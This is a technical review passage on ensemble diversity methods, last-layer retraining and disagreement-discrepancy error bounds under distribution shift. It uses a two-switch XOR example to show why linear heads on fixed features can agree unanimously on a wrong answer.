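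Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, ran a more direct test, using images that varied in shape, colour and texture. They trained standard image networks to classify by one attribute, froze them, and then trained a linear decoder to recover each attribute from the upper layers. The decoder's accuracy shows how well a linear head could express that attribute. When the label depended on only one attribute, the other two were usually harder to decode than from an untrained network, though accuracy stayed above chance. Pretraining on a task that ignores texture can therefore remove some of the texture information that a random network would preserve.

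They also made two attributes each predict the label perfectly. When the two were shape and colour, colour remained almost perfectly decodable, while in AlexNet, one of the networks, shape became less decodable at two upper layers than before training. When the two were shape and texture, shape was more decodable after training, and texture fell below its untrained level at one layer. In each case the network favoured the attribute that was easier to decode before training. Colour was the easiest and texture the hardest, so of the three attributes in the worked example, texture is the most likely to disappear.

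These losses were partial, but a second experiment produced a more severe one. Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network strings of 32 binary digits containing an easy signal and a hard one. A single linear layer could extract the easy signal, while the hard one required combining digits nonlinearly. The network relied on the easy signal even though it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard signal matched it 90% of the time. The decoder could recover the hard signal reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear decoders did little better.

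Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, distinguish what a network has lost from what it fails to use. They train one network on clean data and another on data with a shortcut, such as a handwritten digit in the corner of each photograph that indicates the class. They also train hybrids, in which some layers learn from the shortcut data and the rest from clean data. If a hybrid with early layers from the shortcut data still makes more errors than the clean network, the difference is *core feature forgetting*. Suppose the clean network misclassifies 5% of clean test images, the shortcut network 40% and the hybrid 15%. Forgetting in those early layers then accounts for 10 of the 35 extra percentage points.

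The experiments covered three image data sets and four architectures, with the shortcut present in either 15 of every 16 training images or 127 of every 128. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and deeper layers mostly by forgetting the features that predict the label on clean data. This is a problem for diverse heads, which usually take their input from the deepest layers. Moving the heads one block earlier would probably not solve this, because no single block of layers accounted for the whole effect.

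The network may also never learn the intended concept. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that networks learn the intended feature more slowly when the competing feature is simpler or matches the label more often. Under complete correlation, the competing feature matches the label on every training example.

Training that makes source and target data look alike can erase a concept too. In *domain-adversarial training*, one network is trained to predict from the features whether an input came from the source or the target, while the feature network is trained to make that prediction fail. This is meant to let a head that works on the source data also work on the target data. Suppose the target data in the worked example contains all eight inputs equally often. If the features keep two attributes, any input where they conflict must come from the target. If the features keep only one, source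 and target look the same, with half zeros and half ones. This pushes the feature network towards keeping a single attribute, and shape or colour would fit the source labels and make the two datasets indistinguishable just as well as texture.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) shows more generally that a classifier can be inaccurate on the target even when the features match and the source error is low. The problem is worse when the source and target contain different proportions of cows, because the presence of a cow then helps to distinguish source from target. *Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift* (2021) concludes that forcing the features to match in that case can destroy the classifier's ability to separate the classes. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020)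 proves that the error then can't fall below a certain minimum.

### Changing the pretraining or adding heads

If the features limit what the heads can find, changing the underlying network should matter more than adding heads. Benoit and colleagues tested both changes in 2023. They ran DivDis and D-BAT with two heads or models on ten starting networks. Two had random weights, and eight were pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Some of the pretrained networks had learned from the labels (supervised pretraining) and others from the photographs alone (self-supervised pretraining). The architectures were ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

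The two data sets were Waterbirds-CC, the completely correlated version of Waterbirds, and Office-Home, which has 65 categories of everyday objects. For Office-Home, the source data was product pictures and clip art, and the target data was ordinary photographs. The table gives the accuracy of the best head for DivDis and of the second model for D-BAT. This is the accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background for Waterbirds-CC and the average accuracy for Office-Home.

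| Data and method | Best network | Second-best network | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | ResNet-50, supervised: 67.7% | ViT-B/16, supervised: 57.2% | 10.5 |
| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | ResNet-50, supervised: 70.5% | ResNet-50, self-supervised (MoCo-v2): 49.4% | 21.1 |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | ViT-B/16, supervised: 79.2% | ViT-B/16, self-supervised (MAE): 61.9% | 17.3 |
| Office-Home, DivDis | ViT-B/16, supervised: 70.7% | ResNet-50, supervised: 55.9% | 14.8 |

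No network was best on both data sets. The supervised ViT-B/16 gave DivDis its best result on Office-Home but only 22.7% on Waterbirds-CC. ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to choosing a network, because the network that scored highest on ImageNet did much worse than the best choice in all four comparisons.

Benoit and colleagues then tried to close the gaps by using five heads instead of two on the second-best networks. On Waterbirds-CC, the best D-BAT model stayed at 57.1%, and each of the three extra models scored about 45%. DivDis rose from 49.4% with two heads to a high of 51.7% with three, then fell to 48.4% with five. On Office-Home, D-BAT rose from 61.9% to 62.6% and DivDis fell from 55.9% to 53.1%. In a further test with up to 64 heads, DivDis got worse as they added heads, possibly because its penalty averages over so many pairs of heads that training no longer reduces it properly.

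They also prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. If heads can label the target data in any way, then for N target inputs there can be 2N − 1 heads, any two of which agree on at most half the inputs and none of which is right on more than half. For example, if four inputs have the true labels 0000, the seven heads that answer 0101, 0011, 0110, 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001 meet both conditions. The architecture and the pretraining therefore have to bias the search towards the intended concept.

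On Waterbirds, starting a ResNet-50 from ImageNet-pretrained weights instead of random ones raised worst-group accuracy from 28.9% to 81.3% for DivDis and from 25.3% to 59.1% for D-BAT. Benoit and colleagues also tested how naturally networks learn the rules that each method had found. They labelled images with a rule, trained two new networks on those labels, and measured how often the two agreed on unseen images. The networks agreed 89 to 91% of the time on the inaccurate rules found without pretraining and 84% of the time on the true bird labels, so high agreement did not indicate that a rule was the right one.

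A low score in these experiments does not by itself prove that the features lacked the concept. The features may encode the bird while the heads learn some other rule, or the mix of target data may suit a different penalty.

The same caution applies when heads on fixed features agree. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, trained groups of five classifiers on ImageNet, with everything frozen except the last two layers. When they used the D-BAT or DivDis penalty, the five classifiers gave an average of 1.04 different answers per image on mildly corrupted photographs, so they were unanimous on at least 96% of them. That looks like a limit of the frozen features. But with the authors' own method, which pushes models to disagree on hard training images, five classifiers on the same kind of frozen network gave an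 average of 5.00 different answers. The features allowed far more disagreement than the first two methods had produced. (Five different answers to an ordinary photograph are not much use either, since at most one can be right.)

### Features often keep the concept

The strongest evidence against expecting the shared features to lose the concept comes from *last-layer retraining*. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network normally, freeze all of it except the last layer, and fit a new last layer on a small labelled set in which every combination of class and background is equally common. The new layer is a linear head on φ(x), so if it classifies accurately, a linear head could already express the concept and the original head had not used it.

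On the standard version of Waterbirds, in which 95% of backgrounds match the bird, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on a version in which every background matched, and it scored only 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, against 95.5% for a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The network had kept almost all the information about the bird, even though it seemed to ignore it. This clearly shows that accuracy can be low when the concept is present, in the same architecture and on the same kind of data as in Benoit and colleagues' test.

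ImageNet pretraining probably helped, since many ImageNet categories are bird species, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks that started from random weights. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and the intended concept, which was harder to classify, in its bottom half. When the two halves were completely correlated in training, every network followed the top digit and scored 0% on the worst group. The researchers then trained a new linear head on balanced data to classify the bottom half. For comparison, they did the same with features from a network trained only on the top digits.

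When the bottom half was a handwritten 7 or 9, the new head reached about 99%, compared with 92% from the top-digit features. When it was a coat or a dress, the new head did about as well as the top-digit features, which gave 92.1%. The head could decode the concept, but training on images that contained clothing had apparently added nothing, and general-purpose edge and shape detectors may have been enough. When the bottom half was a car or a truck, the two results were again similar, but the top-digit features gave only 61.4%, compared with 50% from guessing. So the features had mostly failed to capture the concept when it was much harder to learn than its rival.

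With 99% correlation, all three concepts could be decoded at close to the best achievable accuracy. One exception in every hundred training images was enough for the network to learn the harder feature. Diverse heads are meant for source data with no exceptions, the only condition in which this experiment produced a failure.

Later work has mostly supported last-layer retraining but narrowed the conclusions that can be drawn from it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried it on medical data and found that the retrained classifier could still rely on the wrong features. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) attributes part of this problem to pooling, which averages features over the whole image and so mixes those of the object with those of its surroundings. Replacing both the pooling step and the last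 layer worked better, which suggests that some of the missing information is still present just before the point where the heads attach.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested why the method works by varying the balance between common and rare combinations in both the original training data and the data used to retrain the last layer. Retraining helped significantly only when the retraining data was better balanced than the original data. The benefit came from labels that broke the correlation, which a diverse ensemble doesn't have while its heads are training. So even when the features contain the concept, heads fitted to the source labels may not find it.

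Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, identify one reason why linear heads miss a concept that is present in the features. Ordinary training tends towards the head that separates the classes with the smallest weights, and a feature with a large range needs only a small weight. Suppose the animal contributes +1 or −1 to the features, the ground contributes +5 or −5, and the two always match in the source data. The smallest weights that give every source picture a score of at least 1 on the correct side are 1/26 for the animal and 5/26 for the ground. A cow on sand then scores 1/26 − 25/26, about −0.92, and the head predicts "camel".

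Their remedy is *whitening*, which needs no extra labels and transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. In their theoretical model, with the noise level from their experiments and a shortcut that matches 90% of source labels, the intended feature has about 46 times as much influence as the shortcut. Whitening helps least when the correlation is complete. As the match approaches 100%, the ratio falls to 1, and predictions become no better than chance on inputs where the two features conflict.

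All these tests of whether features keep a concept rely on labels or edited images that separate it from its rivals. Kirichenko and colleagues could fit a new head for trucks because they knew to look for trucks. A good result on birds is only indirect evidence that the features keep a concept nobody has thought to test, and it is weaker still if little in the pretraining data depended on that concept.

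## What happens when the features keep the concept but no head can express it?

If the shared features keep the intended concept but no head in the class can express it, all the heads that fit the source labels can agree on a wrong answer. This can happen even when every input has different features, so no information is missing. Adding heads from the same class doesn't help, because none of them can fit the labels and also give the right answer.

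### A light with two switches

A hallway light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. Let the shared features be two numbers, a and b, each 1 if its switch is up and 0 if it is down. The intended concept C is "exactly one of a and b is 1". The source data has three examples: (0,0) with label 0, and (1,0) and (0,1) with label 1. The target data also contains (1,1), whose true label is 0.

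A linear head computes the score

s(a, b) = u·a + v·b + c

and predicts 1 if the score is positive and 0 otherwise. To fit the source labels, it needs

- s(0,0) = c ≤ 0
- s(1,0) = u + c > 0
- s(0,1) = v + c > 0

Its score at (1,1) is then

s(1,1) = u + v + c = (u + c) + (v + c) − c

Both brackets are positive, and subtracting c can't lower the sum because c is at most 0. So every consistent linear head predicts 1 at (1,1), where the correct label is 0.

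Infinitely many heads fit the three labels, including any with c = −1 and both u and v above 1. The exact unanimity test for linear heads also gives the wrong answer here. A linear head can fit the source data plus (1,1) with label 1, but none can fit it plus (1,1) with label 0, so the test returns 1 as the unanimous answer. The labels are correct and the comparison covers every consistent head, so expressibility is the only one of the unanimity guarantee's three premises that fails.

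A head's confidence is no help either. The last equation is the same as

s(1,1) = s(1,0) + s(0,1) − s(0,0)

so a consistent head always scores (1,1) higher than either source example with label 1. Suppose the score is the logarithm of the odds for label 1, as in logistic regression, and a head gives at least 99% to the right label on each source example. It then gives odds of at least 99³ to 1, nearly a million to one, for the wrong label at (1,1).

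The same adding and subtracting gave the right answer for "area of Ohio" because the meaning of that phrase was the sum of what its words contributed. It fails for the light because the light's state is not a sum of what the switches contribute.

### Adding the product

Now give the heads a third feature, the product ab. It is 0 on all three source examples, so its weight makes no difference to whether a head fits them. Here are two heads from the larger class:

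- Head A: a + b − ½
- Head B: a + b − 2ab − ½

| (a, b) | ab | True label | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | −½ | −½ |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 1½ | −½ |

Both heads fit the source labels, but they disagree at (1,1). Head A's rule is "at least one switch is up" and head B's is "exactly one switch is up". The source data always allowed both rules, but linear heads on a and b could represent only head A's. A single true label for (1,1) would now show which rule is right.

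A small nonlinear head does the same without the extra feature if it has two hidden units, p = max(0, a + b) and q = max(0, a + b − 1). On the source data q is always 0, so p − ½ and p − 2q − ½ both fit. Their scores match those of heads A and B on all four inputs.

A larger class of heads makes the disagreement possible but doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. The weight on the product doesn't improve the fit, so training that favours small weights tends to leave it near zero, which gives head A. Pressure to disagree at (1,1) would instead lead to head B.

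### Why more source data need not help

Adding more examples of the same three kinds, however many, would leave every consistent linear head wrong about (1,1). Adding an example of (1,1) would help by showing that no linear head fits all the labels.

*Stable but Hidden* (Sevi and Laulainen, 2026) studies this gap in materials science, where researchers may have measured materials with element A and materials with element B, but none with both. If x_A and x_B are the amounts of the two elements and h is their product, then h is always 0 in the training data, so the functions g and g + λh match on all of it for any λ. The two rules for the light differ in the same way, since a + b − ab is 1 when at least one switch is up, and a + b − 2ab is 1 when exactly one is.

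Sevi and Laulainen prove that this leaves an unavoidable error even for a learner that already knows g. Suppose the truth is either g + λh or g − λh. The training data is the same in both cases, so nothing in it can make the learner predict differently. If the prediction at some input is p, the squared errors in the two cases average

½(p − g − λh)² + ½(p − g + λh)² = (p − g)² + λ²h²

This is at least λ²h², so in one of the two cases the error is at least that large, however much data of the same kind the learner has. The paper's corollary for ensembles is that if all the fitted models leave out h and extend g in the same way, they agree exactly on inputs where the data allows answers 2λh apart.

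They tested this on four sets of about 2,200 catalyst mixtures. Each set used six elements, giving 60 pairs in total. For each pair, they trained models only on mixtures that lacked at least one of the two elements. Disagreement among these models did not predict which pairs would have the largest errors (rank correlation −0.03). They then fitted a correction using 15 measurements of mixtures containing both elements. A correction built from products involving both elements typically had a squared error 25% lower than one built from the same number of other terms, and it did better for 98% of pairs. Once the model included these products, two rules for choosing which mixtures to measure gave almost identical errors, so what the model could express mattered more than the choice between those rules.

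### Too narrow or too wide

A larger head class is the obvious remedy, but it can remove the heads' agreement on unlabelled positions. There are 16 ways to label the four switch positions. Linear heads on a and b can produce 14 of them, all except "exactly one" and its opposite. Leaving out those two was enough to make the consistent heads unanimous at (1,1). With the product of a and b included, the heads can produce all 16, and the consistent ones are unanimous only on positions that someone has already labelled.

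The same is true of any unrestricted class. If an input x has features that differ from those of every source example, changing a consistent head's answer only at x gives another function in the class that still fits every source label. The two heads disagree at x, so the consistent heads never all agree on such an input, even when the right answer is obvious to a person.

Heads from a narrow class often agree unanimously, but the class may exclude C. An unrestricted class is certain to contain C if the features determine it, but then unanimity never occurs on new inputs. Useful agreement requires a class in between that includes C and excludes most of its rivals. Designers can't confirm from the source labels alone that a class includes C. In the light example, linear heads fit those labels perfectly even though none of them can express C.

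Intermediate classes also grow quickly. With 512 features there are 130,816 products of two different features. A linear head that uses all of them can usually fit any labelling of a data set with fewer examples than products, so its class behaves as if it were unrestricted. Designers can instead add only the products they think matter, but they have to guess the missing concept's form in advance.

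Training heads to differ does not solve the problem of an unrestricted class. Benoit and colleagues show this in their Proposition 2, the earlier result that 2N − 1 diverse heads can all do no better than chance on N target inputs. The proof uses a Hadamard code, a list of 2N strings of N binary digits in which any two strings differ in at least half their places. The standard construction needs N to be a power of two, and it works by doubling:

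1. Start with 00, 01, 10 and 11. Any two of these differ in at least one of their two places.
2. From each string, make two longer ones: the string written twice, and the string followed by its opposite. For example, 01 gives 0101 and 0110.
3. Repeat until the strings have N digits.

Doubling the length of the strings preserves the property that any two differ in at least half their places. Suppose two strings of length n differ in d places, where d is at least n/2. If each is written twice, the longer strings differ in 2d places, which is at least n. If only one is followed by its opposite instead of a copy, they differ in d + (n − d) = n places. Both counts are at least half the new length, 2n. The two longer strings made from a single shorter one differ in exactly half their places.

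Each string is one way to label the N target inputs. If we pick any string and flip, in every string, the places where the picked one differs from the true labelling, the picked string becomes the true labelling and the number of differences between any two strings stays the same. Each of the other 2N − 1 strings then differs from the true labelling in at least half the places. With 1,024 target inputs, this gives 2,047 mutually diverse heads, none better than chance. Benoit and colleagues prove a similar result for q classes when q is prime and N is a power of q, with a maximum accuracy of 1/q.

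The proposition shows that such a set of heads exists, but not that training would find one. Neural networks can represent a vast range of labellings, but training favours some rules over others, which acts as a soft restriction on the class. Whether this preference leads to the intended concept depends on the task.

Benoit and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 photographs. They divided the ten classes into two groups of five and made this grouping the true rule. They then chose two artificial rules, one that a plain fully connected network learns easily and one that ResNet-18, a convolutional network, learns easily. All three rules gave the same label on every training picture. The team ran D-BAT with two sets of unlabelled pictures. In the first set, the rule suited to the fully connected network always gave the opposite label to the true rule. The fully connected network reached 89.2%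 accuracy, while ResNet-18 reached 56.7%, little better than chance. In the second set, the rule suited to ResNet-18 always gave the opposite label to the true rule. There, ResNet-18 reached 77.0%, while the fully connected network reached 55.4%, also little better than chance.

### When a Bayesian model class excludes the truth

Bayesian inference gives a weight to every model in the class instead of relying on a handful of heads. It multiplies each model's prior weight by the probability that the model assigns to the observed data, then rescales the results into a *posterior*. With linear heads for the light, and a prior that allows heads with large weights, more source examples move the posterior towards heads that assign probability close to 1 to each of the three source labels. As the calculation with 99% showed, these heads assign an even higher probability to the wrong answer at (1,1).

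Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a general result about classes that exclude the truth. Under their conditions, the posterior concentrates near the model P that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution P₀, which is

average under P₀ of log [ P₀(data) / P(data) ]

Their main conditions are that the prior puts enough weight near this closest model and that the class is not too complex. "Closest" means closest to the distribution that produced the training data. In the light example, linear heads can bring the divergence on the source data arbitrarily close to zero and still be wrong about every case with both switches up.

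However, the posterior may not concentrate on the best wrong model. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that the posterior ends up within a set of models that may have several members, and that it need not converge within that set.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that Bayesian inference can fail in ordinary regression. In their simplest experiment, half the data points had x spread evenly between −1 and 1 and y scattered around 0. The other half lay exactly at (0,0). The simplest model in the class makes the best prediction, which is always y = 0. But every model assumes equal noise everywhere, which is false here. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complex models that predicted badly. In a version with a single large model, the posterior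 did eventually concentrate on the best predictor, but only after far more data than a correct model would need.

Although a posterior that stays spread out can be a sign that the model class is wrong, a narrow posterior is not evidence that the class is right. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) illustrates this by fitting only straight lines to data from a sine curve. As the number of data points rises from 15 to 50 to 250, the range of plausible lines narrows around a wrong line.

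*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes a different kind of posterior, which generally keeps its weight spread over several models when no single model fits. This would suit the sine curve, where the straight line visibly misses the data. It is unlikely to help with the light, because linear heads predict all the source examples correctly, leaving no misfit to detect.

### Ensemble spread misses shared errors

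Ensembles that predict a number often use their *spread*, the variation between members' predictions, as an estimate of how uncertain the prediction is. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, give a short argument for why this can fail. Write member m's error on input x as

error of m = b(x) + δₘ(x)

where b(x) is the part that all members share and δₘ(x) is the part specific to that member. The difference between members m and k is then

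[b(x) + δₘ(x)] − [b(x) + δₖ(x)] = δₘ(x) − δₖ(x)

The shared error cancels from every such comparison, so the spread is the same whether b(x) is zero or enormous.

Gallant and Wilson tested ten networks that forecast daily river flow in 269 catchments in western Canada. The networks had the same design and training data but different random starts. At ordinary flows, the scatter of the actual errors was about twice the spread among the networks' forecasts. It was about four times the spread at the highest predicted flows, and 18 times for the 603 daily records with flows above the maximum in the training period. Part of this gap is measurement error, which is probably larger in extreme floods. The shared error can also come from faulty weather data, so these ratios don't isolate the effect of the model class.

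The spread was still useful for ranking predictions by likely error. Removing the 10% of records with the largest spread reduced the typical error of the rest by 71%, compared with 86% for a perfect ranking. Ranking by predicted flow alone gave 65%, so much of this information was available without an ensemble. Disagreement can therefore show which predictions are likely to be worse while badly understating how wrong they are.

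A test of a blood-clotting simulation in *ParetoEnsembles.jl* (2026) isolates the effect of the model class more directly. The training data came from a version of the simulation with six reaction rates shifted by 30%. The ensemble kept those six rates at their original values and varied ten other parameters, so it could not represent the true system. It still followed the training data closely, because the adjustable parameters compensated for much of the error. But its 95% prediction intervals contained the true values at only 31 to 48% of time points.

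Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that ensemble spread leaves out two kinds of error. *Approximation error* is the error that remains even for the best model in the class. *Estimation bias* is systematic error in the model that training finds, and it can occur even if the class contains the true function. In their main example, limits on training kept an ensemble from learning a rapidly changing curve, and the members agreed closely where they were wrong. This is estimation bias, so agreement can be unreliable even when the class contains the true function.

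Jiménez and colleagues regard approximation error as less of a concern for deep networks, because many of them can approximate any function. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that ensembles from too narrow a class count approximation error as noise in the data, and that sufficiently expressive models don't have this problem. This is a good reply for ensembles of whole networks, but not for linear heads on fixed features, which can't approximate "exactly one". It also brings back the dilemma, because a class that can approximate any function has consistent members that disagree about almost every new input.

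*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that linear and quadratic classifiers give different uncertainty estimates for the same points. It adds that choosing the wrong class of model is common in practice and hard to detect.

Changing the network can reveal some shared errors. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies each of a smaller and a larger network on five kinds of medical image. On some of the data sets, the larger networks disagreed with one another about images that all 50 smaller ones had misclassified, and about some that all 50 had classified correctly. Both networks had more weights than there were training images, so the larger one may have helped by learning better rules that the smaller one could also have expressed.

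### Can simple heads on pretrained features express human concepts?

The light example gives linear heads only two raw features. A large pretrained network computes hundreds or thousands, and each layer combines the previous layer's outputs nonlinearly. If one of the final features responds to "both switches are up", a linear head can express "exactly one switch is up". DivDis also trains the shared network together with its heads, so training could in principle create such a feature.

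Researchers test this by fitting a *linear probe*, a linear classifier, to frozen features using labels for the concept. Kirichenko and colleagues' retrained last layer is in effect a linear probe, and it classified birds with 92.9% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Holstege and colleagues' 2026 work on whitening also suggests that a linear head can express the concept, since rescaling the features would be useless if it could not. For everyday visual concepts like these, which resemble the categories in the pretraining data, the main risk is probably not that linear heads cannot express the concept.

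A high probe score does not establish that a head can express the concept in the sense the unanimity guarantee needs. Suppose both switches are up in 1% of the probe's test cases. The rule "at least one switch is up" then scores 99%, although it is wrong whenever both are up. If all four switch positions are equally common, the best linear head scores only 75%. A probe therefore has to be tested separately on combinations that are rare or absent in the source data, which is how Kirichenko and colleagues reported their results. Even their 92.9% accuracy in the worst group means that about one bird in 14 in that group is misclassified, and linear heads could agree on the wrong answer for those pictures.

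Sevi and Laulainen's second experiment suggests that pretrained features reduce the problem of missing combinations but don't eliminate it. They took frozen features from MACE-MP, a large pretrained model of atoms and materials, and fitted simple predictors, including a linear one, to rank materials by stability. For 30 pairs of elements, they compared training on all the data with training after removing every material that contained both elements. Removing these materials made the rankings worse for 90% of pairs, and for most pairs it did more harm than removing the same number of other materials. The median drop in rank correlation was small, at 0.023. Restoring 32 of the removed materials, chosen at random, recovered a median of 26% of the loss in the subset of pairs where they tried it.

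## Can a failed search for a dissenting head certify the agreement?

A failed search certifies the agreement only if the search would have found a dissenting head had the agreed answers been wrong. When diverse heads agree, training has already searched, without success, for a head that fits the source labels but answers differently on the target data. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use this kind of search to bound a classifier's error on target data without target labels. They train a critic to disagree with the finished classifier and compute the bound from the largest disagreement they find. The bound is reliable on many data sets, but it depends on an assumption that fails in both of the earlier examples of a missing concept.

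### From a critic to an error bound

The method starts with a trained classifier h, which could be the rule that a unanimous ensemble shares. Rosenfeld and Garg freeze h and train a critic to give the same answers as h on source data and different answers on target data. For any two classifiers h and g, write ε_S(h, g) for the share of source inputs on which they differ, and ε_T(h, g) for the share of target inputs. Their *disagreement discrepancy* is

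Δ(h, g) = ε_T(h, g) − ε_S(h, g)

Now put the intended concept C in place of g. The share of inputs on which h differs from C is simply h's error, so Δ(h, C) is h's target error minus its source error. Adding the source error to both sides gives the lemma behind the method:

target error of h = source error of h + Δ(h, C)

Designers can measure the source error, but they need target labels to measure Δ(h, C). Rosenfeld and Garg therefore use the critic in place of C. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as C's, then

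target error of h ≤ source error of h + Δ(h, critic)

For example, suppose h is wrong on 2% of source inputs, and the critic differs from h on 10% of target inputs and 1% of source inputs. The bound is 2% + 10% − 1% = 11%. The critic can disagree with h on a few source examples if this raises its disagreement on the target data by a larger amount.

These percentages come from finite samples, so the full bound adds a margin. With n_S source examples, n_T target examples and an acceptable failure probability δ, the margin is

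√[ (n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T) ]

With 10,000 source examples, 10,000 target examples and δ = 1%, the bound's sampling-error term is 3.4 percentage points, which raises the bound from 11% to 14.4%. With 68 target examples, as in the smallest of Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, the term is at least 18 points.

A valid bound limits the error rate over the whole target sample, not the error rate on the inputs where h and the critic agree. In the example, they agree on 90% of target inputs, and all of h's errors could be among those. The error rate on the agreed inputs could be as high as 11/90, or 12.2%, before adding the sampling margin.

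### A weaker assumption than expressibility

The bound assumes that Δ(h, C) is no larger than Δ(h, critic). This holds if the head class contains C, because C is then a permitted critic and the best critic must do at least as well. It can also hold when no head can express C, because the critic only has to disagree with h often enough, and those disagreements don't have to fall on the inputs that h gets wrong.

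The example with shape, colour and texture illustrates this when all eight inputs are equally common in the target data. Texture is the intended concept, but the shared features have lost it. Let h be the shape head. The colour head agrees with h on both source examples and disagrees with it on half the target inputs, so the bound is 50%. This equals the shape head's true error, even though no head can express texture. Half of the shape head's errors are on inputs where the two heads agree.

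Rosenfeld and Garg give several reasons to expect the assumption to hold. The true labelling is fixed, and nobody chose it to make h look bad, whereas the critic is trained to do so. If the true labels were the worst possible ones for h, its accuracy on target data would be 0%, which they regard as practically unheard of. They also cite evidence, including Kirichenko and colleagues' work on last-layer retraining, that linear heads on deep features can express accurate rules even for shifted data. Finally, the assumption only needs to hold for the classifier whose error they want to bound.

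They combine these reasons into a simplicity principle. If every reasonably simple labelling that roughly fits the source labels implies that h has low target error, they consider it more likely that h has low target error than that the true labelling is very complex.

This is a sensible default, but "simple" here means simple for a head that uses the given features. Texture and "exactly one switch is up" are simple concepts for a person, but the linear heads in the earlier examples could express neither. Even if nobody chose the true labelling to defeat h, the critic can still miss it, because the critic's features usually come from the same network as h. If training discarded texture because the source labels didn't require it, both h and the critic lack it.

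Designers also cannot check the assumption separately from the bound. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, the lemma makes the two equivalent.

### The bound on a lost concept and an inexpressible one

In the version of the texture example where shape and colour always match, the critic fails completely. The source and target data contain the same two combinations of shape and colour, in equal shares. If a critic contradicts h on one combination, its score rises for half the target data and falls by the same amount for half the source data. Every critic therefore scores 0. The source error is also 0, so the bound is 0%, while the true error is 50%.

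The same thing happens whenever the shared features have the same distribution in the source and target data. Every critic then disagrees with h equally often on both, so the bound equals the source error, whatever the true target labels are.

In the example of the light with two switches, the critic yields a high error bound, but one still below the true error. Suppose the three source positions are equally common and the target data contains only (1,1), where both switches are up. Every consistent linear head wrongly predicts 1 there, so h has a true error of 100%. A linear critic can predict 0 at (1,1) only by disagreeing with h on at least one source position. The critic with score a − b − ½ disagrees with h on only one source position, (0,1). Its discrepancy is 1 − ⅓ = ⅔, the largest possible for a linear head, so the bound is 67%.

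The bound is also too low under a milder shift. If (1,1) makes up 30% of the target data and the three source positions share the rest equally, the best linear critic gives a bound of 20%, while the true error is 30%. If the heads could also use the product ab, the critic could learn "exactly one" and the bound would be correct in both cases.

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, give a more general bound that accounts for these shortfalls. Let g be the permitted head with the smallest sum of source error and target error, and call that sum λ. Wherever h differs from C, either h differs from g or g differs from C. So

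target error of h ≤ ε_T(h, g) + target error of g

By the definition of discrepancy, ε_T(h, g) equals ε_S(h, g) + Δ(h, g), and ε_S(h, g) is at most the source error of h plus the source error of g. Putting these together gives

target error of h ≤ source error of h + Δ(h, g) + λ

Because g is a permitted head, the best critic's discrepancy is at least Δ(h, g). With λ included, the bound no longer needs an assumption about C, provided that the search finds the best critic. In both examples, λ is exactly what the original bound lacked:

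| Example | Source error | Largest discrepancy | Bound without λ | λ | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture lost, shape and colour match | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| "Exactly one", target only (1,1) | 0 | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅓ | 1 |

Computing λ requires target labels. Mishra and Liu set it to zero in practice because one labelling function usually applies to both source and target data. But a shared labelling function doesn't guarantee that λ is zero when the class of heads is restricted. In both examples, the same rule produces all the true labels, but λ is positive because no permitted head follows that rule.

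Newer theory has not removed the λ term. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, shows how to train a classifier whose bound omits the source error of the best head in the class. The remaining terms are a discrepancy, which designers can estimate from unlabelled data, and λ, which they generally cannot. Stavropoulos notes that λ is unavoidable in the worst case.

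### Results on eleven data sets

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image collections, including everyday objects, satellite pictures and tissue slides for tumour detection. The shifts ranged from blurred or frosted pictures to slides from new hospitals. They trained the networks by several methods and set δ to 1%. One group of critics used the full features from just before the network's last layer. The other used only the *logits*, the scores h gives each class, which restricts the critic much more. Here the gap is the average distance between the bound and the true error.

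| Critic's inputs | Training of the network | Bound held | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full features | Ordinary and other non-adversarial methods | 100% | 28 points |
| Logits | Ordinary and other non-adversarial methods | 98.9% | 15 points |
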